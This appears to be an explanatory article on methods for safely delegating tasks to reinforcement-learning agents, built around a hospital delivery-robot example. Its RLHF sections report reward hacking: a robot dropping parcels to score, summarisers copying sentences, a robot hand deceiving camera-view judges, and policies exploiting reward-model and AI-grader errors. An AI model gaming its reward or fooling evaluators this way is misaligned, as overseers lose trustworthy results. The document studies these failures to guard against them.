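# Reinforcement learning from human preferences compared with inverse reinforcement learning, constrained optimisation and safe exploration

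## The delegated task and how its training can fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Engineers have used it to play board games, control robots and adjust large language models to what people want. In a delegated task, a person gives the agent some account of what counts as doing the task well, and the agent chooses its own actions. The person who demonstrates, judges, corrects or stops the agent's behaviour is its overseer.

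Four families of methods help with delegation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns a score from people's comparisons of behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a score from demonstrations. Constrained policy optimisation trains an agent under an explicit limit on harm, and safe exploration governs how the agent gathers experience. Engineers can combine these methods because they act on different parts of the learning process.

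### States, actions and scores

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and, for every state *s* and action *a*, the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that it takes action *a* in state *s*. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions *s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁ and so on.

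Every step earns a reward *r*, which may be negative. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here τ is the trajectory and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a point that arrives three steps from now counts as 0.729 of a point now. Because both the environment and the policy involve chance, the measure of a policy is its expected return, J(π), which is the average return over all the trajectories it might produce. Training is a search for a policy with a high J(π). The agent usually starts without information about the effects of its actions and learns them by acting.

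A designer can score harm separately from reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition, in which a cost function assigns a cost to each step, just as the reward function assigns a reward, and a limit *d* caps the expected discounted sum of costs, C(π). A policy is feasible if C(π) ≤ *d* for every cost that has a limit. The task is to find the feasible policy with the highest return. A decision process with these costs and limits is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In practice, using a separate cost instead of a negative reward means that the designer doesn't have to decide how many points of reward a unit of cost is worth.

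### A delivery robot with three routes

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. The short route takes 2 minutes but cuts through a crowded waiting area, where the robot bumps into someone or something on one trip in ten. The middle route takes 4 minutes, with a collision on one trip in fifty. The long route takes 7 minutes through an empty service corridor, with no collisions. To keep the arithmetic simple, a whole trip counts as one decision. The state is "loaded at the pharmacy", the three routes are the actions, and the trajectory ends at the ward. The robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses one for each minute, without discounting. Each collision adds a cost of 1.

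The staff would give up 60 points of task reward to avoid one collision. A route's true value to the hospital is its task reward minus 60 times its expected collisions. For the short route, this is 8 − 60 × 0.10 = 2. A separate hospital rule limits the robot to 0.03 expected collisions per trip.

| Route | Minutes | Expected collisions a trip | Task reward | True value | Within the limit of 0.03? |
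|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 0.10 | 8 | 2 | No |
| Middle | 4 | 0.02 | 6 | 4.8 | Yes |
| Long | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Yes |

The robot starts with very little of the information in this table. The figure of 60 reflects the staff's preferences, which they have probably never put into numbers, and the robot has not yet driven down the corridors to which the collision rates apply.

The limit applies to an average, so the middle route satisfies it even though some trips on that route will end in a collision. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways of writing a safety constraint. Some are much stricter and require every run to stay within a cap with probability one. If the hospital set such a cap at zero collisions, only the long route would satisfy it.

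### Pursuing the wrong objective

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early account of what can go wrong in training, sorts accidents by where in the process the mistake occurs. The designer may write down the wrong objective, in which case the agent does harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Or the designer may have a sound way of judging behaviour that is impractical to use often, so the agent extrapolates badly from a few judgements. Or the objective may be correct and the harm may come from the learning itself, for instance when the agent has to try actions whose consequences it does not yet understand, a problem known as unsafe exploration. Researchers still organise much of the field around the distinction between unsafe exploration and a wrong objective.

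If the hospital's engineers train the robot on task reward alone, it takes the short route through the waiting area, because that route's reward of 8 is higher than the 6 and 3 of the others. Yet the short route has the lowest true value of the three. More practice does not help, since a better learner settles on the same route sooner. Amodei and colleagues call this a negative side effect, which arises because an objective that covers only one aspect of the environment implicitly gives no weight to the others. They also describe reward hacking, in which the agent finds an easy solution that satisfies the formal objective but defeats its purpose. If the robot's software registers a delivery whenever the parcel leaves the tray, then dropping the parcel outside the pharmacy door takes no time and scores 10, more than any of the real routes.

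The natural way to fix the side effect is to penalise each collision. Any penalty between 25 and 150 points makes the middle route best. Below 25 the robot still prefers the short route, and above 150 it takes the long one. But calculating this range requires the collision rates, which nobody has before training. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make this objection to penalties in general. A designer cannot check in advance which penalty will give the level of safety they want. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing.

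### Breaking a limit in exchange for reward

Now suppose the engineers get the fine exactly right, at 60 points, and the robot moves to an emergency ward where fast delivery matters three times as much. The task rewards become 24, 18 and 9. After subtracting the expected fines, the routes are worth 18, 16.8 and 9, so the robot takes the short one and causes more than three times as many collisions as the rule allows. The robot has made no error about the objective, but the hospital meant the rule to hold however much fast delivery mattered, and the training replaced it with a fine that a larger task reward could outweigh.

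OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated robot tasks for research on this problem, makes the same point with a self-driving car. If the fine for a collision is fixed and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving can become worthwhile. The alternative is to fix the acceptable collision rate and let the training procedure adjust the fine until the car meets that rate. For the robot on the emergency ward, the fine would have to rise from 60 to above 75 before the middle route became the better choice.

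If a hospital trusts its figure of 60 points for a collision, then the short route seems right for urgent medicine and the rule seems mistaken, to the extent that the rule has no other purpose. The case for a limit rests on the figure being uncertain, or on harms that people are unwilling to trade. Ray and colleagues add that there is usually a point at which a safety requirement is met, and further reductions no longer make the system meaningfully safer. A limit expresses that point directly, whereas a fine subtracts the same number of points for every collision.

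### Doing harm before it has learned

A robot can have the right objective and the right limit and still hurt people, because it has to learn the collision rates by trying the routes. Rare collisions take many trips to measure, and each trip risks another collision. Suppose the robot tries each route 100 times and then always takes the middle one. The expected number of collisions in those 300 trial trips is 12, or 0.04 a trip, which is above the limit. At 60 points each, they would lose the hospital 720 points. Shortening the trials doesn't help much, because ten trips on the short route have about a 35% chance of passing without a collision, and a robot that had none would conclude that the most dangerous route was also the best.

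Common exploration rules do nothing about this, because they either choose some actions at random or treat untried actions optimistically, as Amodei and colleagues point out. Engineers can hard-code an override, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Engineers can also let the agent practise in a simulator, where collisions hurt no patients. But Ray and colleagues expect simulators to be hardest to build where people are involved, which is where safe training matters most. Safe practice also doesn't correct the objective. A robot rewarded only for speed would still go straight through a real waiting area after training without a single real collision.

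The same separation appears in language models, where the prompt is the state and the response is the action. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to be more helpful while tracking its safety margin, the amount by which it cleared a requirement of harmlessness. Training for helpfulness alone pushed the margin down to about −0.9. A baseline method that adjusts the penalty for violations during training stayed near the boundary, but 43.5% of the successive policies it produced violated the requirement. The method that Chen and colleagues propose kept the estimated margin positive throughout, but helpfulness rose less, from 2.39 to 2.74, compared with 2.94 for the baseline. The experiment was small, with three runs, only eight trainable parameters in the language model, and another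 model's scores in place of human judgements. Still, it is a clear example of a method that can converge to a safe policy but produces unsafe ones during training.

### Four approaches as parts of one system

The four approaches need different things from people, and they make very different promises about the training period.

| Approach | What it takes from people | What it assumes is already known | What it optimises | Promise about the training period |
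|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Judgements of which of two pieces of behaviour is better | How such judgements relate to return | The return that a learned reward model predicts | None |
| IRL | Demonstrations of the task | That the demonstrator acts close to optimally | The fit between a reward function and the demonstrations, then a policy's return under that function | None, though demonstrations can reduce the need to explore |
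| Constrained policy optimisation | A cost and a limit | A reward function, and a way to measure the cost | Expected return within the limit | Varies: some algorithms guarantee the limit during training, some only after convergence, some never |
| Safe exploration | A limit, and often a cautious policy to start from | That the starting policy is safe, or a usable model of the environment | Return, while keeping to the limit throughout learning | Yes, usually with high probability, if the assumptions hold |

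RLHF has no entry in the last column because people judge the agent's behaviour only after it has happened. In the version described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compare short clips of the agent's own behaviour, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. A person can mark the clip with the collision as the worse one, but only after the robot has collided.

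The safety guarantees of constrained policy optimisation depend on the algorithm, and sources sometimes disagree about the same one. Achiam and colleagues claim that their algorithm nearly satisfies the limits at every update. They also explain that the update with the full guarantee takes steps too small to be practical, and that their working algorithm approximates it. Wachi and colleagues mark in a table which algorithms have theoretical guarantees of safety during training or after convergence, and they give this algorithm neither mark.

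The "yes" for safe exploration is also conditional. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) prove that their method stays within the limit in every training episode with high probability, if it starts with a safe policy to fall back on and the environment is regular enough for a model to learn. They also note that methods with guarantees often struggle on complex tasks, while methods that scale typically fail to ensure safety during learning. The hospital robot is an easy case because it can fall back on the long corridor.

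In practice the rows overlap. Ray and colleagues propose constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration. A standard criticism is that constraints only move the problem, because somebody still has to write a correct cost function. They reply that techniques that learn a reward from people can also learn a cost. They conjecture that a learned cost would also transfer better between tasks, since "do not hit anyone" applies whatever the robot is carrying. Chen and colleagues apply the idea of learning a cost from people in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), where evaluators compare the same two trajectories once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also add safe exploration.

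A hospital could combine these methods to train its robot. Porters demonstrate the long route, which gives the robot a safe initial policy. Nurses compare recordings of trips, and a reward model learns from their choices how much a minute matters to them. Management sets the cost limit at 0.03, and a safe exploration method lets the robot try the middle route only as evidence about it accumulates. Each part depends on the others working correctly. If the bump sensor that measures the cost misses light contact with a drip stand, the robot can keep knocking into drip stands, during training and afterwards, while staying within its limit on every trip.

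## Learning the objective from human comparisons

RLHF builds an objective from people's comparisons of behaviour. The hospital staff couldn't tell an engineer that avoiding a collision is worth 60 points to them, but they could watch two trips and say which they preferred. The method suits tasks in which people recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it, including tasks they can't demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one.

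Overseers compare pairs because people find it hard to give consistent scores. When Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, they found that people struggled to make fine distinctions with absolute numbers. Tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores.

### From comparisons to a reward model

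The procedure begins with a policy that already does something, however badly. Engineers run it, pick out pairs of trajectories or short clips, and ask an overseer to choose the better of each pair. They then fit a reward model, usually a neural network, which takes in behaviour and puts out a number. Fitting it requires an assumption about how numbers relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two returns:

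P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in return into a probability. Equal returns give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins.

Suppose a hospital overseer knows how often each route leads to a collision and judges the routes by their true values, which are 2 for the short route, 4.8 for the middle route and 3 for the long route. The overseer then prefers the middle route to the short one with probability σ(2.8) = 0.94, the long route to the short one with probability 0.73, and the middle route to the long one with probability 0.86.

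The engineers see only the choices. They adjust the reward model's predicted return, R̂, to minimise this loss over all the comparisons:

L = −Σ log σ(R̂(preferred) − R̂(rejected))

A comparison adds little to the loss when R̂ scores the preferred trajectory well above the other, and a lot when R̂ scores it well below. If the overseer picks the middle route over the short one in 94 of 100 comparisons, the loss is lowest when R̂ scores the two routes ln(94/6) = 2.75 points apart, close to the true gap of 2.8. The gap can be estimated only because six choices went the other way. If all 100 choices favoured the middle route, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, and no particular value would fit best. Comparisons also determine only the differences between scores, so adding 10 points to every route's score would not change the predicted probability of any choice.

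### Training the policy on the learned reward

The reward model now stands in for the overseer, who could never judge every action of an agent that needs thousands of hours of experience. In most current versions, the policy trains on the predicted reward minus a penalty:

maximise E[R̂(τ)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, normally the one that training started from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the behaviour the new policy produces, so it is zero when the two policies match and large when the new policy often does things that the reference policy rarely did. A larger β penalises this divergence more heavily.

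Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. The reward model has learned from the starting policy's behaviour, so its predictions become unreliable elsewhere. In their writing tasks, people judged only the style of a passage, and the penalty kept the passage coherent by keeping the policy near the original language model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it a policy could settle on a single high-scoring answer.

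When the agent makes one choice, such as a route or a complete response to a prompt, this objective has an exact solution:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp(R̂(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training therefore multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's reward, and grows faster when β is smaller. If the robot starts by choosing among its three routes at random, and the reward model has learned the true values exactly, the results are as follows.

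| Policy | Short | Middle | Long | Expected collisions a trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.040 |
| β = 3 | 20% | 51% | 28% | 0.031 |
| β = 1 | 5% | 82% | 13% | 0.021 |

With β = 3 the robot breaks the hospital's limit of 0.03, although its reward is correct. The penalty holds it close enough to its starting habits that it still takes the short route on a fifth of its trips. Any β below about 2.8 would satisfy the limit, but engineers would need the collision rates to work that out, and nothing in the objective refers to a limit at all. (Some versions of RLHF learn a separate model of harm for this reason.)

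The robot's starting behaviour matters as much as β. Suppose it had first learned to imitate porters who take the long route on 90% of trips and each of the other two routes on 5%. With β = 3, it would then have about 0.005 collisions a trip and would still take the long route 88% of the time, even though the middle route is better.

The last step is to repeat the process by running the improved policy, collecting comparisons of its new behaviour and refitting the reward model. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, notes that language model projects often skip this step because of the cost and use one fixed set of comparisons. They can still generate fresh responses to train on, because a language model's environment only appends each new word to the text so far. A delivery robot can generate new behaviour only by driving down the corridor or practising in a simulator.

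### The experiments that established the method

Researchers had been learning rewards from comparisons for years, mostly on small problems with hand-designed features, before Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep neural networks in 2017. They trained the agent, collected judgements and fitted the reward model at the same time. Their algorithm did not penalise the agent for departing from a reference policy. It allowed for careless overseers by assuming that 10% of answers were random, however obvious the right choice was.

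Each test task had a known reward, which the experimenters hid from the agents learning from comparisons. On eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a jointed figure run, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched those trained on the real reward. Agents trained with 1,400 comparisons that a program generated from the real reward did slightly better than those trained on it directly, perhaps because the learned reward was also higher for behaviour that usually leads to success.

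Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, each with 5,500 human comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on comparisons did better than one trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, it never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

The training took little human time. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, each comparison took three to five seconds, and each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of judging. Overseers saw less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment (about 0.1%, according to the published abstract by Christiano and colleagues). The experimenters also used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed. But the evidence is weaker than the number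 of tasks suggests, because each robotics result with human judges comes from a single run, and one of the researchers did the judging on two of those tasks.

Ziegler and colleagues then applied the method to language, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Overseers picked the best of four continuations of a passage. After the model was trained on 5,000 such choices about style, people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. For summaries, the researchers collected 60,000 choices, and the results reflected the judges as much as the method.

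### Where human comparisons stand in 2025 and 2026

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that RLHF had become the central method for fine-tuning leading language models, and gives GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat as examples. Reward models trained on human choices are now one of several sources of reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses trained reward models, rules that a program can check, and the judgments of another language model. Human comparisons remain useful for preferences that are too complex to write as rules, such as which of two sound answers is more helpful.

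Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, keeps the human comparisons but drops the separate reward model. It uses the exact solution above in reverse. If a policy is optimal for some reward, then that reward equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and the extra term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. With β = 1 the robot takes the middle route 82% of the time and the short route 5%, from an equal start. The logarithm of the ratio between those shares is 2.8, exactly the difference in true value. DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the policy directly:

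L = −Σ log σ(β log [π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)] − β log [π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

DPO uses ordinary supervised training on a fixed dataset, without generating responses during training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than standard RLHF and did as well or better on summaries and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with much simpler implementation and more stable training. DPO still depends on the overseers' judgement and the Bradley–Terry assumption, so it inherits the flaws of both.

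With AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons instead of people, sometimes following written principles, and the rest of the pipeline can stay the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports successes in language-model training and in control tasks with no human involvement. Many newer AI judges produce explanations with their verdicts. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that write out a verdict and can include their reasoning, whereas older ones produced only a number.

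Automatically checked rewards replace human judgement with a program. For a mathematical problem, the program checks whether the answer is correct and whether it is in the right format, and the model earns points for each. Such checks avoid the errors of a learned reward model, but they are hard to write for proofs, or for answers that people can express in many equivalent ways. The designer also again faces the problem of writing down the objective, as with the robot software that registers a delivery whenever a parcel leaves the tray.

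### What overseers can and cannot judge

So far we have assumed that the overseer knows the collision rates. Suppose the hospital instead shows its judges only delivery times. They now compare the routes by task reward (8, 6 and 3) and prefer short to middle 88% of the time. Training on their choices with β = 1 makes the robot take the short route on 88% of trips, with 0.09 expected collisions per trip. The average true value falls to 2.3, below the 3.3 the robot achieved by choosing at random. More comparisons from the same judges would only make the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking.

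In a similar case, which Casper and colleagues take from earlier work, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. The judges watched flat images of the three-dimensional scene, and the hand learned to move between the judges' viewpoint and the object, which looked the same as reaching for it.

Casper and colleagues call this problem tractable, meaning that better RLHF could deal with it. For example, engineers could show the judges a second camera angle, or put the bump sensor's log next to the delivery times. Casper and colleagues call a problem "fundamental" if RLHF can reduce it but not solve it, so it needs a different method or other safeguards. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp.

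One fundamental problem is that people judge hard tasks badly even with all the information and plenty of time. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which evaluators of machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having no time limit. People under pressure also rely on shortcuts, and training on their judgements favours outputs that satisfy those shortcuts. The summarising models of Ziegler and colleagues became "smart copiers", as the researchers call them, which copied whole sentences from the article and skipped the preamble. Judges preferred the results to summaries that people had written. The researchers had told them to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Some judges seem to have checked accuracy by looking for copied sentences, and a reward model trained on their approval can't distinguish good summaries from ones that are easy to approve.

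Comparisons also lose information because they record which option won but not by how much. They therefore favour the option that wins more often, even if the other is better on average. Suppose a nurse with the hospital's true values compares one recording from the short route with one from the middle route. In 88% of such pairs neither trip has a collision, and the faster trip looks better. The nurse would choose the middle route only about 20% of the time, although it is worth more than twice as much on average. A reward model may still learn that collisions are terrible if its input includes the collisions in the recordings, but if its input is only the choice of route, it will learn that the short route is best.

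Judges also disagree with one another. Casper and colleagues report agreement rates of 63% to 77% in three well-known language-model projects. Standard reward models treat disagreement as noise, so where people really want different things, the model learns the majority's preference. If a hospital's day staff care about speed and its night staff care about quiet corridors, a single reward model will reflect the preferences of whichever shift did more of the labelling.

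When tasks are hard to judge, the usual approach is to give judges help, such as a language model that points out possible errors or a list of criteria to check one by one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded medical and scientific answers against such lists. Its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with human graders, about as well as human graders agree with each other. That makes them reasonable substitutes for one more human grader, but it doesn't show that they are reliable on questions that the human graders get wrong. The paper treats the panel as a stronger reference, not as the truth.

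### When training exploits the reward model

Even with excellent judges, the reward model will make some errors, and training tends to exploit them. Suppose the model has learned from comparisons of the three routes that short trips are good and collisions are bad, but has seen no examples of a robot dropping its parcel outside the pharmacy door. Such a trip takes no time and involves no collisions, so the model extrapolates to a score of 10, even though the parcel never reaches the ward. The untrained robot does this by accident on 1% of trips and takes each of the three routes on 33%.

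| Training | Parcels dropped | Reward model's average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| β = 4 | 5% | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| β = 3 | 8% | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| β = 2 | 20% | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| β = 1 | 82% | 9.0 | 0.8 |

As the penalty weakens, the reward model's score climbs steadily, while the true value rises slightly and then collapses. β = 1 gave the better policy with a perfect reward model, but with one bad extrapolation it gives a robot that drops four parcels in five and rarely collides with anyone because it rarely drives. The same reward model ranks all three real routes correctly, so a test on ordinary comparisons would not reveal the fault. Researchers therefore distinguish a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons from the quality of the policy trained with it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* traces this distinction to earlier evaluations.

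Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in language models. Measuring it with people would have taken too many judgements, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human and supplied the "gold" score. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which the researchers trained smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models and watched the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed these curves:

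Best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged and uses the reward model to pick the best of n responses. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, and the best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). The researchers fitted the best-of-n curve to data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more data raised the gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. A larger policy did not over-optimise more.

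If the reward model's errors were only independent random noise of a well-behaved kind, choosing high-scoring responses would bring smaller gains than expected, but the gold score would never fall. Because it does fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that there must be another cause, such as less well-behaved errors. The dropped parcel would be an example of such an error, because its score is wrong in the same direction every time.

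They also found that the KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, much as ending the training sooner would have, without improving the curve itself. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, the penalty is useful only if somebody knows roughly where the peak is. Because a model stood in for the human in these experiments, the curves measure one model's errors against another model's scores and can't reveal errors that both share.

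DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. The policies, especially the smaller ones, relied on easy features such as longer answers. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

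Measurements from 2025 and 2026 make it harder to name a safe distance from the reference policy. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output and trained Pythia models of three sizes. The 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models drifted steadily from the reference policy without immediate collapse, while the 2.8-billion model drifted similarly but over-optimised severely. The bonus also does not pull the policy back towards the reference, whereas the KL penalty grows as the policy drifts. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticises earlier work for taking the reward model as given, without asking how much divergence its preference data can support. It treats preference data and divergence as separate budgets. In the robot example, a few comparisons that included dropped parcels would have made β = 1 a good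 choice again.

A policy can exploit very ordinary errors in a reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy apologised more and more until training collapsed. AI judges also make errors, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to measure how far a policy exploits them. One AI grader supplies the reward during training, and the panel of three regrades the same answers against the same criteria. A gap between the two scores suggests that the policy is exploiting the training grader. This method would miss a fault in the criteria, because the grader and the panel both use them.

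### Fresh comparisons and what they can repair

The main defence against these errors is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's behaviour and refit the reward model, which many projects don't do. If the hospital's engineers stop at β = 2, where the robot drops one parcel in five, and collect new comparisons, the judges will see dropped parcels and reject them, and the refitted reward model will give drops a low score.

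Both early studies support this. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the agent that played Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless identical rallies. Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting judgements during training on one of their two summarisation datasets, and people preferred the resulting model to one trained on a fixed set of judgements 71% of the time. For the simpler style tasks, a fixed set worked about as well, so the benefit seems to depend on how much training has to change the policy.

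Casper and colleagues explain that it is hard to decide when to collect new labels. Engineers who ask for them too often waste the information in the old ones, but if they wait too long, the policy moves into regions where the reward model is unreliable, and nobody can easily tell without labels from those regions. Casper and colleagues suggest monitoring the KL divergence, or training several reward models and checking for disagreement among them. Relabelling can also entrench a mistake. If an early reward model scores the middle route too low, the robot stops taking it, so it disappears from the recordings and no later comparison can correct the score.

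*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work on repeated rounds of RLHF in which retraining the reward model slowed over-optimisation, but each round helped less than the last. New comparisons also help only with errors that the judges can see. For example, judges who saw only delivery times would not know that the fastest delivery was one in which the parcel was dropped.

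Still, a learned reward that people keep correcting usually works better than a formula that a designer writes once, and Casper and colleagues list reduced reward hacking among RLHF's advantages. They recommend combining RLHF with other safeguards that fail in different ways. A robot in a real hospital would need some of those safeguards from its first trip, unless the judges could start by comparing imagined trips.

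## Learning the objective from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from how someone does the task. The hospital's porters weigh travel time against collisions on every trip, so engineers who record enough trips can work out from the porters' routes how much extra time they would accept to avoid a collision.

Engineers first record the demonstrator's states and actions, then assume a rule for how behaviour depends on reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this rule a behavioural model. The engineers then search for a reward under which the rule would produce the recorded behaviour, and train a policy on that reward. Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms differ mainly in the rule they assume and in how they choose among the many rewards that fit.

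### Explaining a perfect demonstrator

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Their rule is that the demonstrator always takes the best action. Let a₁ stand for the action the demonstrator takes in each state. The demonstrator's policy is then optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

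Here R lists the reward of every state, P_a contains the transition probabilities under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives the expected return from each state if the demonstrator keeps following the same policy, so the condition means that no other action leads, on average, to states with a higher expected return. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains that this form is useful because standard linear programming software can search quickly for a reward that satisfies it.

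Many rewards make the demonstrated behaviour optimal, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Suppose a porter always takes the middle route, and the engineers know that each minute subtracts one point. Any collision weight between 25 and 150 explains this behaviour. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward with the largest gap in value between the demonstrated action and the next best one, while preferring small and simple rewards. The gap is largest at a weight of 50, where the middle route is worth 5 and the other two are worth 3 each. A robot using this weight would correctly take the middle route. But if builders closed the middle corridor, it would rate the short and long routes equally, although the long one is one point better for the hospital.

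This method assumes that the demonstrator always chooses optimally, so it maximises a margin and has no likelihood. If the porter took each of the three routes even once, no single collision weight would explain all the trips.

### Matching what the demonstrator achieves

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed to perform as well as the demonstrator without necessarily recovering the true reward. They assume that reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes and collisions. The expected discounted total of each feature under a policy π forms a list μ(π), the policy's feature expectations, and the expected return is

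J(π) = w · μ(π)

where w holds the unknown weights. If the robot's feature expectations equal the porters', its return equals theirs whatever the weights are. If the two lists lie within a distance ε of each other, the returns differ by at most ε, provided that the sizes of the weights sum to no more than 1.

The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin falls below ε. The designer can then pick a policy by inspection, or let the agent draw one at random before each run, with probabilities that bring the average features close to the demonstrator's. With k features, Abbeel and Ng prove that the following number of demonstrations is enough to succeed with probability 1 − δ:

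m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

This bound does not depend on the number of states, so a large building need not require more demonstrations than a small one if the same few features matter in both.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated highway, where one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The learned policy resembled the demonstrated style in every case, although without a true reward they could only judge this by eye and by comparing features. When the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, the algorithm learned a reward weight of +0.23 on collisions, compared with −0.08 for the style that put avoiding them first. In another style the driver ignored other cars, and the weight on collisions was still slightly positive.

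Suppose the porters take the middle route on 82% of trips, the long route on 13% and the short route on 5%. They average 4.3 minutes and 0.021 collisions per trip. Only one mix of the three routes gives those averages, so a robot that matches them exactly also takes the short route, through the crowded waiting area, on 5% of trips.

### A likelihood for imperfect demonstrators

Brian Ziebart and colleagues addressed noisy and imperfect behaviour in 2008 in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Among all the distributions that fit the demonstrations, their method picks the one with the highest entropy, so that it assumes as little as possible beyond the data. The resulting demonstrator usually takes good actions and sometimes takes worse ones, with probabilities that fall exponentially as the value drops:

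π_w(a | s) = exp(Q_w(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q_w(s, b))

Q_w(s, a) is the reward for the action plus the discounted value of what follows, including a bonus for the entropy of later choices. The engineers choose the weights that make the recorded actions most probable, by maximising

L(w) = Σ log π_w(a_t | s_t)

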